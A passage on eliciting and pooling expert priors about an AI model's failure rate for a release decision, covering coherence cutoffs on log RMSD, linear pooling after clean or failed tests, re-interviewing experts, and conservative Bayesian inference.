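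The same would happen with AI. An expert who answers "1 in a million" to every scenario is perfectly coherent and would approve the release without any tests. An expert who considers each scenario separately will round some answers and misjudge others, so a cutoff on the log RMSD would tend to exclude this more thoughtful expert and keep the dogmatic one.

Linear pooling would make this worse after a clean run. If the analyst gives equal weight to the dogmatic expert and the one with the Beta(1, 999) prior, 10,000 clean tests raise the dogmatic expert's share to 92%. If one of those tests fails, that share falls to 11% instead. Pooling can therefore correct the problem only after the model has failed, but the release rule is meant for deciding before failures reach the public.

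The analyst would do better to interview an incoherent expert again before setting any weights. Many problems will turn out to be missing zeros or misread questions, which a private conversation can reveal without pressure from the group. The analyst should ask about the particular answers that conflict, not urge the expert to lower their RMSD. A perfectly coherent expert also needs a second interview if their answers barely change from one hypothetical result to another. The analyst could ask what result would change the expert's mind, and why 10 failures in 1,000 tests would not.

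If the analyst wants to weight the experts, it is better to weight them by their accuracy on failure rates that researchers have already measured than by the coherence of their answers. Any rule for excluding experts should be set before the answers arrive, and the developer should publish the result with and without the excluded experts' answers.

An expert whose estimates for eight imagined test runs remain inconsistent may still have good grounds for being 50% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, perhaps from watching several similar models after release. Conservative Bayesian inference can use that belief without the inconsistent estimates.
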